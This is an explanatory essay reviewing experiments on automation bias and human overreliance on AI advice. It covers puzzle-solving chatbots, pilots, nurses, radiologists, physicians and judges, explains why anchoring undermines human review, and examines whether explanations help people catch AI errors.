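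People consulted the chatbot on 49.9 per cent of puzzles under a time limit and 53.9 per cent without one, although Shaw and Nave had expected people in a hurry to rely on it more. Asking a chatbot takes time, so a deadline leaves less time both to ask it and to check its answer. The time limit did hurt people who received a wrong answer from the chatbot. They rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves only 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.7 per cent across all three studies. Some of them may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

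When the chatbot was right, however, its regular users solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles with a limit of 30 seconds each, well above what people achieved alone with unlimited time. An officer with sixty claims to decide has the same incentive to use her software, and she will mostly be better off using it as long as it is right.

In the pooled results, people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had more than four times the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. People one standard deviation higher in either need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thought) or fluid intelligence (which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute test) had at most half the odds. The link with trust could run in both directions, because participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and relying on the chatbot may have led them to trust it more.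 In Study 2 alone, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot.

Payment and feedback had the clearest effect. Together they raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and the rate at which they followed right advice from 87.6 to 92.2 per cent. People had become better at telling good advice from bad. If they had only grown more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have followed right advice less often. In terms of the rule, the payment raised L and the feedback corrected p.

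Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so their experiment cannot show which one reduced overreliance. Other experiments suggest that each can help. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance with payment alone, and Jones and colleagues found that people needed feedback to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Even with both payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's Study 3 still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

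### Was deferring a mistake?

Anyone who had used ChatGPT before had little reason to expect a chatbot to fail half the time on simple puzzles, so the participants' low estimate of p was arguably sensible. It was wrong because the experimenters had made the chatbot fail that often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found the effect named in its title using questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and it leaves open whether the effect would be as large with a usually reliable AI. Rarer errors would do less damage in total but would also give people less practice at catching them, and we cannot tell from the experiments so far how these two effects balance out.

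Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not lower people's overall scores. In Study 1, accuracy averaged about 51 per cent with the chatbot, across its right and wrong answers, and 45.8 per cent without it. A participant who copied every answer would have scored about 50 per cent, so deferring was no worse than the average participant's own reasoning. People who thought harder had less to gain from the chatbot. In Study 3, participants who received payment and feedback solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles alone and 63.3 per cent with the chatbot available. Almost no one asked the chatbot and then checked its answer, which would have produced higher scores than either copying or working alone.

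The stakes were also low. Wrong answers in Study 1 had little consequence, and under the rule, checking isn't worth the effort when L is close to zero. Twenty cents is not much more. An officer whose mistake could cost a family its rent has more reason to be careful, although professionals accept wrong advice too. Low stakes explain the rise in confidence less well, because a person who skips a check that isn't worth the effort can still remember skipping it. But if she believes the AI is nearly always right, it is reasonable for her to feel more confident after hearing its answer.

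Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior. Nave told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But he and Shaw worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

The experiments do not quite establish that surrender is a distinct state of mind. Shaw and Nave counted a person as having surrendered if she consulted the chatbot and adopted a wrong answer, but she might have accepted it unread, checked it badly, or already had the same wrong answer in mind. The evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy is stronger.

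Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the main alternative, that overreliance is a strategic choice about effort. The response to payment and feedback fits their account well. Shaw and Nave think people are doing more than saving effort, because they treat a fluent answer as authoritative and no longer feel the doubt that would start them thinking. The effect persisted among people who were paid to be right, which fits that view somewhat better, though 20 cents may have been too little. The disagreement matters to an agency because easier checks and clearer consequences should change what its officers do if they are weighing whether a check is worth the effort, but officers who don't notice that they are deferring won't weigh this at all.

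### Experience with AI and agreement with its advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) was an early test of whether people grow out of this as they learn about AI. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from what they believed to be an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

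People with the least background in AI switched after the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this interpretation, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

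The data support the curve better than they support that last step. The AI's advice was right or wrong at random, and the rates combine both cases, so a person who switched 16 per cent of the time may have been discerning or merely stubborn. The sample also included few real experts. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI perfectly, and "experience" meant things like having written some code or used an application they recognised as AI. The study dates from before chatbots became a daily tool, so its curve may not hold for people who now use them at work.

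Participants also judged people and machines by different standards. They switched more often for the human analyst when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when it said that the adviser was still being tested. Many people seem to have trusted an unproven machine more readily than an unproven colleague.

People may also accept AI advice without checking it because they agree with it. Someone who already favours what an adviser recommends has little motive to examine its reasons, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning. The paper's own experiment separated agreement with an adviser's conclusion from agreement with the values behind it. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas,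 such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because being present matters. Another made the same recommendation, but because it would leave her free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would support her family.

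When asked which adviser they would consult, people most often chose the one that shared their values but not the decision those values favoured (40 per cent of cases). They chose the adviser that matched both in 31 per cent of cases, and the one that matched only the decision in 29 per cent. So people do not simply look for an adviser that confirms their choice, but they may be more open to a recommendation they would otherwise resist if it comes with reasons they share. An adviser that has learned someone's values could therefore persuade them to make a bad decision as easily as a good one.

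The experiment did not test that directly. It measured which adviser people preferred, and the dilemmas had no right answers, so it cannot show whether anyone relied on bad advice. The researchers also inferred people's favoured decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking them what they would do.

The preference for the third adviser disappeared when people considered the same advisers for new tasks, and many wanted no adviser. They declined an adviser in 12 per cent of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. People evidently care about the difference between advice and action when asked beforehand. An officer who has slipped into accepting every recommendation has in practice let the software act for her, though nobody asked whether she wanted that.

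## Why a human reviewer is not an independent check

An officer who opens every file may still miss the software's mistakes, because she sees its recommendation before she reads the documents. In Chapter 8 of *Human-AI Teaming*, the National Academies committee rejects the common assumption that a person can oversee an AI system and independently correct its errors. It concludes that people often anchor on the recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it.

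Anchoring is the influence of a starting point on later judgements. An officer who reads the claimant's letter first learns why the claimant's income changed in March, but if she has just seen a score of 82, she is looking for something wrong with the claim and may take the same letter as an excuse. She can truthfully say that she read the whole file, even though the score affected how she read it.

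### Review in series and in parallel

Engineers make a system more reliable by adding a second component in parallel, so that the system fails only if both components fail. A person and an AI would work this way if each judged the case separately. According to the committee, they work in series. The AI's output feeds into the person's judgement, so an error by the AI can cause an error by the person.

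The committee takes this account from a 2012 textbook by Endsley and Jones, and Endsley chaired the committee. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society repeats it in a policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, which cites the textbook and the committee's report. The three documents therefore count as one argument, and its strength depends on the experiments behind it.

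### Twenty errors or eighty

Suppose again that the software is wrong about 100 claims in 1,000, and that an officer working alone would get 20 per cent of claims wrong. If her mistakes are independent of the software's, she will get 20 of those 100 claims wrong, and 20 errors will get through. If she sees the advice first and accepts 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, 80 errors will get through.

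| How the officer works | Software errors that get past her |
|---|---|
| Alone, with mistakes unrelated to the software's | 20 |
| Alone, but the software's difficult claims are difficult for her too (she gets 40 per cent of them wrong) | 40 |
| After seeing the advice, accepting 80 per cent of what is wrong | 80 |

The figure of 20 assumes that she is no worse at judging the claims the software gets wrong than the rest. That is optimistic, because a missing document or an unusual contract can mislead a person as well as a program. The middle row of the table allows for this shared difficulty, which would raise the figure from 20 to 40 even if she never saw the advice. Only the increase from 40 to 80 comes from seeing it.

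The figure also assumes that somebody settles every disagreement correctly. Working alone, the officer would get 180 of the other 900 claims wrong, so she and the software would disagree on 260 claims. She would be right on 80 of them and the software on 180. If the agency tossed a coin for each, it would get about 130 wrong. Adding the 20 shared errors makes about 150 mistakes, more than the software makes alone. To improve on the software, a supervisor would have to settle more than 180 of the 260 correctly, or about 69 per cent. The certain gain from separate judgements is a list of 260 claims that need a second look, including 80 of the software's 100 errors.

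The figure of 80 may also make the officer look better than she is, because it leaves out any correct advice she rejects. Her acceptance rate is an assumption, although people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment accepted wrong answers about as often.

Adding reviewers does not help much if each one sees the earlier judgments. Suppose the AI score is wrong on 100 claims and the first officer accepts 80 of those errors. If a second officer sees the score and her colleague's approval, and also accepts 80 per cent of the errors that reach her, 64 will still pass. If both officers instead judged the claims separately, with unrelated error rates of 20 per cent, they would both be wrong on only four of the 100.

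### The committee's 30 to 60 per cent

The committee writes that when an AI is wrong, people are "much more likely (30–60%)" to err than when they receive no advice. It cites three studies but does not say whether the range is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, though two of the studies suggest which it is.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and a computer filled in details such as fuel use. Another ten could also ask the computer to suggest a route, and the last ten saw a suggestion automatically. In one of the four cases, the computer suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together, because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

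One of the ten pilots who worked without suggestions chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who saw it automatically. In groups this small, chance alone could easily produce the three-pilot gap between the first and last groups.

Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's suggestion plotted routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who had no suggestions, so most of them did consider alternatives. Several plotted a better route to the west but rejected it only because of moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering that the storms along it might move. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

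Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for this. In an earlier case, pilots who had to draw their own route leg by leg zoomed in on the point where it passed the storm and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots shown a finished route looked at the national map and thought the route seemed fine. The researchers admit that they too had not foreseen that uncertainty about the weather would matter in that case.

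The suggestions also helped. In a case where the northern route was faster, four of the ten unaided pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's suggestion went north.

The second study, Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), tested how pilots handle ice on aircraft. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where ice had formed, and nine had a display showing what to do about it. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with having no aid, accurate information improved the pilots' handling of the ice and inaccurate information made it worse. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), reporting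 on the wider engineering project, give stall rates of 30 per cent without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information.

The difference between 30 and 89 is 59 points. This figure and the 30 points in the route-planning study match the committee's range, so the committee probably meant percentage points. Expressed as a relative increase, the effect would be much larger, with four times as many poor routes and about three times as many stalls.

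If the stall figures held generally, such an aid would have to be right more than about 83 per cent of the time to reduce stalls. Pilots with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would stall on about 39 per cent of approaches, more often than pilots without one.

The third citation, to work by Olson and Sarter in 1999, fits the committee's sentence less well. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) and *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined whether pilots notice when an automated system proposes something that conflicts with their instructions. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when the automation did more than they expected. This is evidence of poor checking, but the summaries of the two works don't mention a comparison with pilots working unaided.

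Olson's later paper, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, helps explain those misses. It describes how pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking the ones that should confirm what they expect. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits that the pilot entered earlier. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it.

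A reviewer can go wrong when the system gives no warning as well as when it gives bad advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not alert them. An officer who reads only the claims her software flags will make errors of omission, however carefully she reads them.

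The committee also cites a 2005 study in which air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft, and a 1995 study in which image analysts with automated target recognition rarely outperformed both the system and people working alone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which student volunteers made errors about 65 per cent of the time when a computer gave them false prompts, even though their instruments contradicted the prompts. All of this evidence concerns older automation, and much of it comes from simulators and tasks done under time pressure. Newer experiments have tested nurses and doctors.

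### Nurses and radiologists

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by the developers of Joint Activity Testing, a method for measuring how people perform when an AI does well, moderately or badly. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

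The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases. With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse. Suppose a nurse without AI rates emergencies an average of three points higher than other cases. If she does 100 per cent worse with AI, that gap disappears. At 120 per cent worse, she rates emergencies slightly lower than other cases.

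The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy when they had no AI. A human check should be most valuable in these cases, and nurses judging them independently would have caught the errors. But when the nurses saw the misleading prediction, they consistently got the same cases wrong. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference.

The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, so they don't show the tool's average effect. Nearly all the participants were students, and the researchers have an interest in showing that their testing method is needed. They believe the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants didn't lack effort or consciously leave the decision to the AI. This agrees with the committee's account, but a rating of concern can't show what someone was thinking.

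*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a similar weakness. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category. They believed an AI was suggesting the category, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

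| Mammograms rated correctly (per cent) | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. An agency or hospital that looked only at those cases would not know that some of its reviewers were much better than others at catching mistakes. But even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

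The experiment compared radiologists given right suggestions with those given wrong ones, but not with radiologists working alone, so it does not show how much the wrong suggestions harmed their performance. Some of the difference may come from right suggestions improving it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI, and wrong recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline.

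### Physicians with language models

Training in the use of AI does not seem to protect physicians from an AI adviser's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians diagnosed less accurately when they received erroneous recommendations from a language model than when they received error-free ones. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial measured how much the adviser's errors reduced accuracy, but not how either group would have done without an adviser.

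*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of seeing bad advice from the effect of a difficult case. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 cases chosen for their difficulty. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced the same kind of suggestions, but the physician couldn't see them.

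The assistant helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave that diagnosis first 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't.

The second figure is evidence that the physicians were not an independent check, even without anchoring. A patient's symptoms could suggest many wrong diagnoses, so two independent judges would rarely choose the same one. The cases probably misled the physicians and the assistant in the same way. The assistant also heard only the conversation, so neither of them learned of a symptom the physician failed to ask about.

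The 17-point difference is the best estimate of the effect of seeing the wrong suggestion, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the true effect could be zero. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. If the figures are roughly right, more of these errors happened because the cases were hard for both the physician and the assistant than because the physician anchored on the suggestion. Hiding the advice until the physician had decided would then prevent fewer than a third of them.

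*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the notes would look alike whether or not physicians checked the chatbot's work if it mostly reached the conclusions they would have reached anyway. Only cases in which the chatbot was wrong could show whether physicians were checking it.

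Physicians can also make too little use of a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. The model may have influenced them so little partly because they had to decide what to ask it, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram.

### Judges who override risk scores

Judges provide the clearest evidence that people do not always defer. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia courts after the state gave judges a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges often departed from what the scores implied, and they used them less over time.

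In particular, judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score tended to rate as high-risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and they attribute this partly to the judges' discretion. The leniency may still be justified, because a judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and think he deserves a shorter sentence because of his age. The score predicts only the risk of reoffending, which is one of several things a judge has to consider when sentencing.

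Bail decisions allow a fairer test, because the judge's task is closer to what the algorithm predicts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

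A reviewer who often disagrees with an adviser is not necessarily a good check on it. Most of the bail judges in this study overrode the algorithm without knowing anything that made their overrides more accurate. If an agency counted overrides to prove that its officers were exercising judgement, the count would not distinguish the best of these judges from the rest.

These findings are more consistent with the experiments on nurses and radiologists than they might seem. The judges in Virginia overrode the score but were also influenced by it, much as a buyer can reject the asking price for a house and still offer more because of it. In addition, some of a judge's reasons for departing from a score at sentencing do not apply to a radiologist choosing a category for a mammogram. How strongly people anchor on advice probably varies with the task, and none of these studies provides a rate that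 an agency could apply to its own officers.

### Why the order matters

If the officer judges a claim before she sees the software's score, an error in the score cannot affect how she reads the letter. She may still be wrong for the same reason as the software, but her answer is at least a second opinion. Once she has seen the score, her judgment is no longer independent. She has to resolve any disagreement between the score and her own reading, and she may resolve it badly.

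The committee says that whether people form a judgement before or after seeing advice is one of the things that significantly affect the quality of decisions, and it cites the route-planning experiment. That experiment is weak evidence for the claim because it did not compare pilots who decided before seeing the advice with pilots who decided after. It compared pilots who saw a suggestion automatically with pilots who could ask for one or had none. In the case with the poor suggestion, the groups with automatic and optional suggestions differed by one pilot. The reasoning about parallel checks supports judging first better than this study does.

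The form of the advice can matter for a similar reason. In the icing experiment, wrong information did more harm when the display told pilots what to do than when it only showed where the ice was. A pilot who sees the location of the ice still has to work out a response, and may notice a problem with the information while doing so. The committee also describes a 2021 study of helicopter routes in which pilots tended to follow a single suggested path even when better ones were available. They were more likely to find the best route when the display showed the limits they had to stay within and several possible paths.

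Advice that leaves more to the person takes longer to use. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a direct command may be better when a pilot must respond to a stall at once, even if the command may sometimes be wrong. A benefits officer rarely faces that kind of emergency, so her software could show her that the March and April payslips differ and let her find out why before it recommends suspending the payment.

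Asking people to decide before they see the software's recommendation has drawbacks, but it gives the agency two answers to compare. If an officer records "pay" and the software then recommends "suspend", a supervisor can see that the claim needs attention, even if the officer later changes her mind. If the officer sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, the supervisor won't see any disagreement.

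## What explanations do, and what happens in unfamiliar cases

An agency could also keep the score at the top of the screen and make it easier to judge. The software might show beside the 82 that it had counted the claimant's change of income in March and two employers in one year. An officer who saw these reasons could object to a bad one. Much of the work on explainable AI rests on the hope that people will judge advice better when they can see more of how the model works. Most experiments suggest that explanations improve people's judgment only when they include something people can check.

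The officer's judgement matters most when a claim is unlike those the software learned from. Suppose its developers trained it on claims from people with regular wages. A fruit picker then applies for support, and the software gives her a high score because she had no income for three months. An officer who knows about seasonal work might spot the mistake if the software showed the reason for the score.

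### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same population as the AI's training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. A change from one population to another is called distribution shift. "Familiar" and "unfamiliar" below refer to the AI's training, so an unfamiliar case may be routine for the person who decides it.

Researchers usually split one set of records at random, train an AI on one part and use the rest to test both the AI and the people it advises. The test cases therefore resemble the training cases, which favours the AI. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued that this leaves people little to contribute. They expected people to notice more of an AI's mistakes in cases unlike its training data, and to learn more from explanations they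 could experiment with than from fixed ones.

They tested both ideas on three tasks. Two concerned recidivism, which here means reoffending or breaking the terms of release. With the ICPSR data, collected by the US Department of Justice, people predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial. With the COMPAS data, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, BIOS, people read a short online biography and guessed whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

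Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by leaving part of each dataset out of the training. They trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases. They trained the COMPAS model on defendants aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model on biographies of at least 281 characters. They chose these cutoffs to reduce the AI's accuracy as much as possible, so the size of the drop does not indicate what would happen in a real court.

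The AI in all three tasks was a linear classifier, a far simpler program than a language model. It gives each feature of a case a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The recidivism models used only seven features, such as age, race and prior arrests, so a screen could show almost everything about them.

For each task, 1,296 online workers took part, 216 in each of six conditions. They practised on a few cases and then decided 20 new ones, ten familiar and ten unfamiliar. Static help was the AI's prediction, with colours marking the features that counted for or against it. With interactive help, people could also edit the case, for instance by making a defendant older or deleting a word from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

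| Help during practice | Help while deciding | Saw the AI's predictions while deciding |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| Static | None | No |
| Static | Static | Yes |
| Interactive | None | No |
| Interactive | Static | Yes |
| Interactive | Interactive | Yes |

No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiments compare two kinds of explanation but cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

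### What happened in the unfamiliar cases

Working alone, the AI was more accurate than people in every comparison except one, unfamiliar defendants in the ICPSR data.

| Accuracy (per cent) | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| BIOS | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

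On familiar cases, people did worse than the AI in all three tasks and all six conditions, even when they had its help. On unfamiliar cases, the gap narrowed in nearly every condition. People still did clearly worse than the AI on biographies, and some groups did slightly better than it on defendants, but no group beat it by a statistically significant margin.

Much of the narrowing happened because the AI got worse. Its accuracy on the ICPSR data fell by 13.4 percentage points when the defendants were unfamiliar, while the accuracy of people working alone fell by 5 points. About half of the test defendants had broken the terms of their release, so a coin toss would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, and matching an AI that scores 55 per cent takes little skill.

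More encouragingly, people in all six conditions of the ICPSR task agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when the defendants were unfamiliar. The same happened in some of the COMPAS conditions, but agreement with wrong predictions did not generally fall with biographies. There, the gap narrowed mainly because people agreed with more of the AI's right predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer biography made people more confident in their own answer and so more willing to contradict the AI when it was right.

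Agreement with the recidivism models' wrong predictions also fell among people who never saw the predictions, so they cannot have been rejecting bad advice. They and the models must have made different mistakes about young defendants more often than about older ones. This probably explains part of the fall in the other groups too, so that fall does not by itself show that people sensed when the models were unreliable.

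On unfamiliar cases, people who saw the AI's predictions generally agreed with more of the wrong ones than people who did not see them, even though every prediction came with an explanation. This is what one would expect if people anchor on advice. The predictions did make people more accurate at the biography task, where the AI was much better than they were, but not at either recidivism task.

So the officer may do relatively better on the fruit picker's claim than on a routine one, but an agency can't rely on that. Whether people rejected more of the AI's errors in unfamiliar cases depended on the task. The participants were also online workers with no experience of deciding who should be released, and judges might have done better. Each experiment used a single sharp cutoff in age or length to create unfamiliar cases, whereas real claims can differ from the training data in many small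 ways at once.

### Explanations that people liked

Interactive explanations were no better than static ones at raising accuracy or reducing agreement with wrong predictions. But in the recidivism tasks, people who had the interactive ones while deciding were more likely to call the AI's help useful. An agency that asked its officers whether they liked a new explanation screen could easily get a favourable answer even if the screen did not improve their decisions.

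Interactive explanations may also have reinforced people's biases. After the ICPSR task, participants named the three features that most influenced them. Those who used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than other participants did, and prior convictions less often, although prior convictions were among the best predictors in the data. In the COMPAS task, those who used interactive explanations named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues treat this as a preliminary finding. Race was one of the three features most closely associated with reoffending in the COMPAS data, so some participants may have picked up a pattern from the model. The researchers included race and sex to see how people would use them, and they say that an AI in real use should not include either.

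Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study help explain why seeing the weights had so little effect. One participant dismissed the AI's view of a drug offence because they considered the offence minor. Another asked why the model counted a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release, which seemed backwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose. The display showed the weight correctly, but not why the pattern existed or whether it held for the defendant they were judging.

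The benefits officer would have the same difficulty with "two employers in one year". She would know that this raised the score, but not whether it should have. In the recidivism tasks, the model was almost fully transparent, and people still had no good way to decide when it was wrong.

### Persuasion without information

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a table of weights and also more persuasive. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, summarises earlier research as showing that explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. An AI that reaches a wrong answer will usually give reasons for it. If the officer reads that a claimant "failed to report a second job", she has one more reason to suspend the payment, even if the claimant has no second job.

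The National Academies committee uses Lee and See's account of trust to describe several ways an explanation can lead a person to trust a system. It may make her feel safe, or it may use the vocabulary of her profession, so that she trusts the system as she would a colleague. It may also let her follow the reasoning and find it sound. Her trust depends on the quality of the reasoning only in this last case, and following the reasoning takes time and sometimes more knowledge than she has. The committee warns that explanations can cause overreliance even when they contain no meaningful new information.

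An explanation can also be convincing while having little to do with how the AI reached its answer. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's decision process. An unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide the reason for a failure.

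Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation on problems that most participants could not solve. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

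| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (per cent) | Wrong answers accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but the reasoning trace left it unchanged. The trace also raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, which is an improvement. People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. However, each group had only 25 people, so each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, and chance could easily produce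 a difference of seven points.

Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with only 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. Yet a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards to justify the answer, so it did not show how the first model had worked.

In a larger test, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them and was right on 75 per cent of the listings. Some saw only its advice, others also saw an explanation, and some saw two further assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details.

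Explanations raised people's acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Their rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points because people agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right. There was no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the most accurate group, which had both the explanations and the separate assessments, scored 66.9 per cent, below the 75 per cent it would have scored by accepting all the advice.

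The separate assessments were meant to help people notice doubtful advice from the AI, but people accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. If the same changes carried over to harder cases, they would lower people's accuracy wherever the AI was right less than about 55 per cent of the time. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used was close to that threshold for unfamiliar defendants in the ICPSR data, where it was right 55.0 per cent of the time.

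People accepted more advice when they could see that the two assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or disagreed. The participants had no way of knowing that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. It was reasonable for them to find it reassuring, since outside the experiment agreement between two sources may well be a sign that advice is good.

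### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

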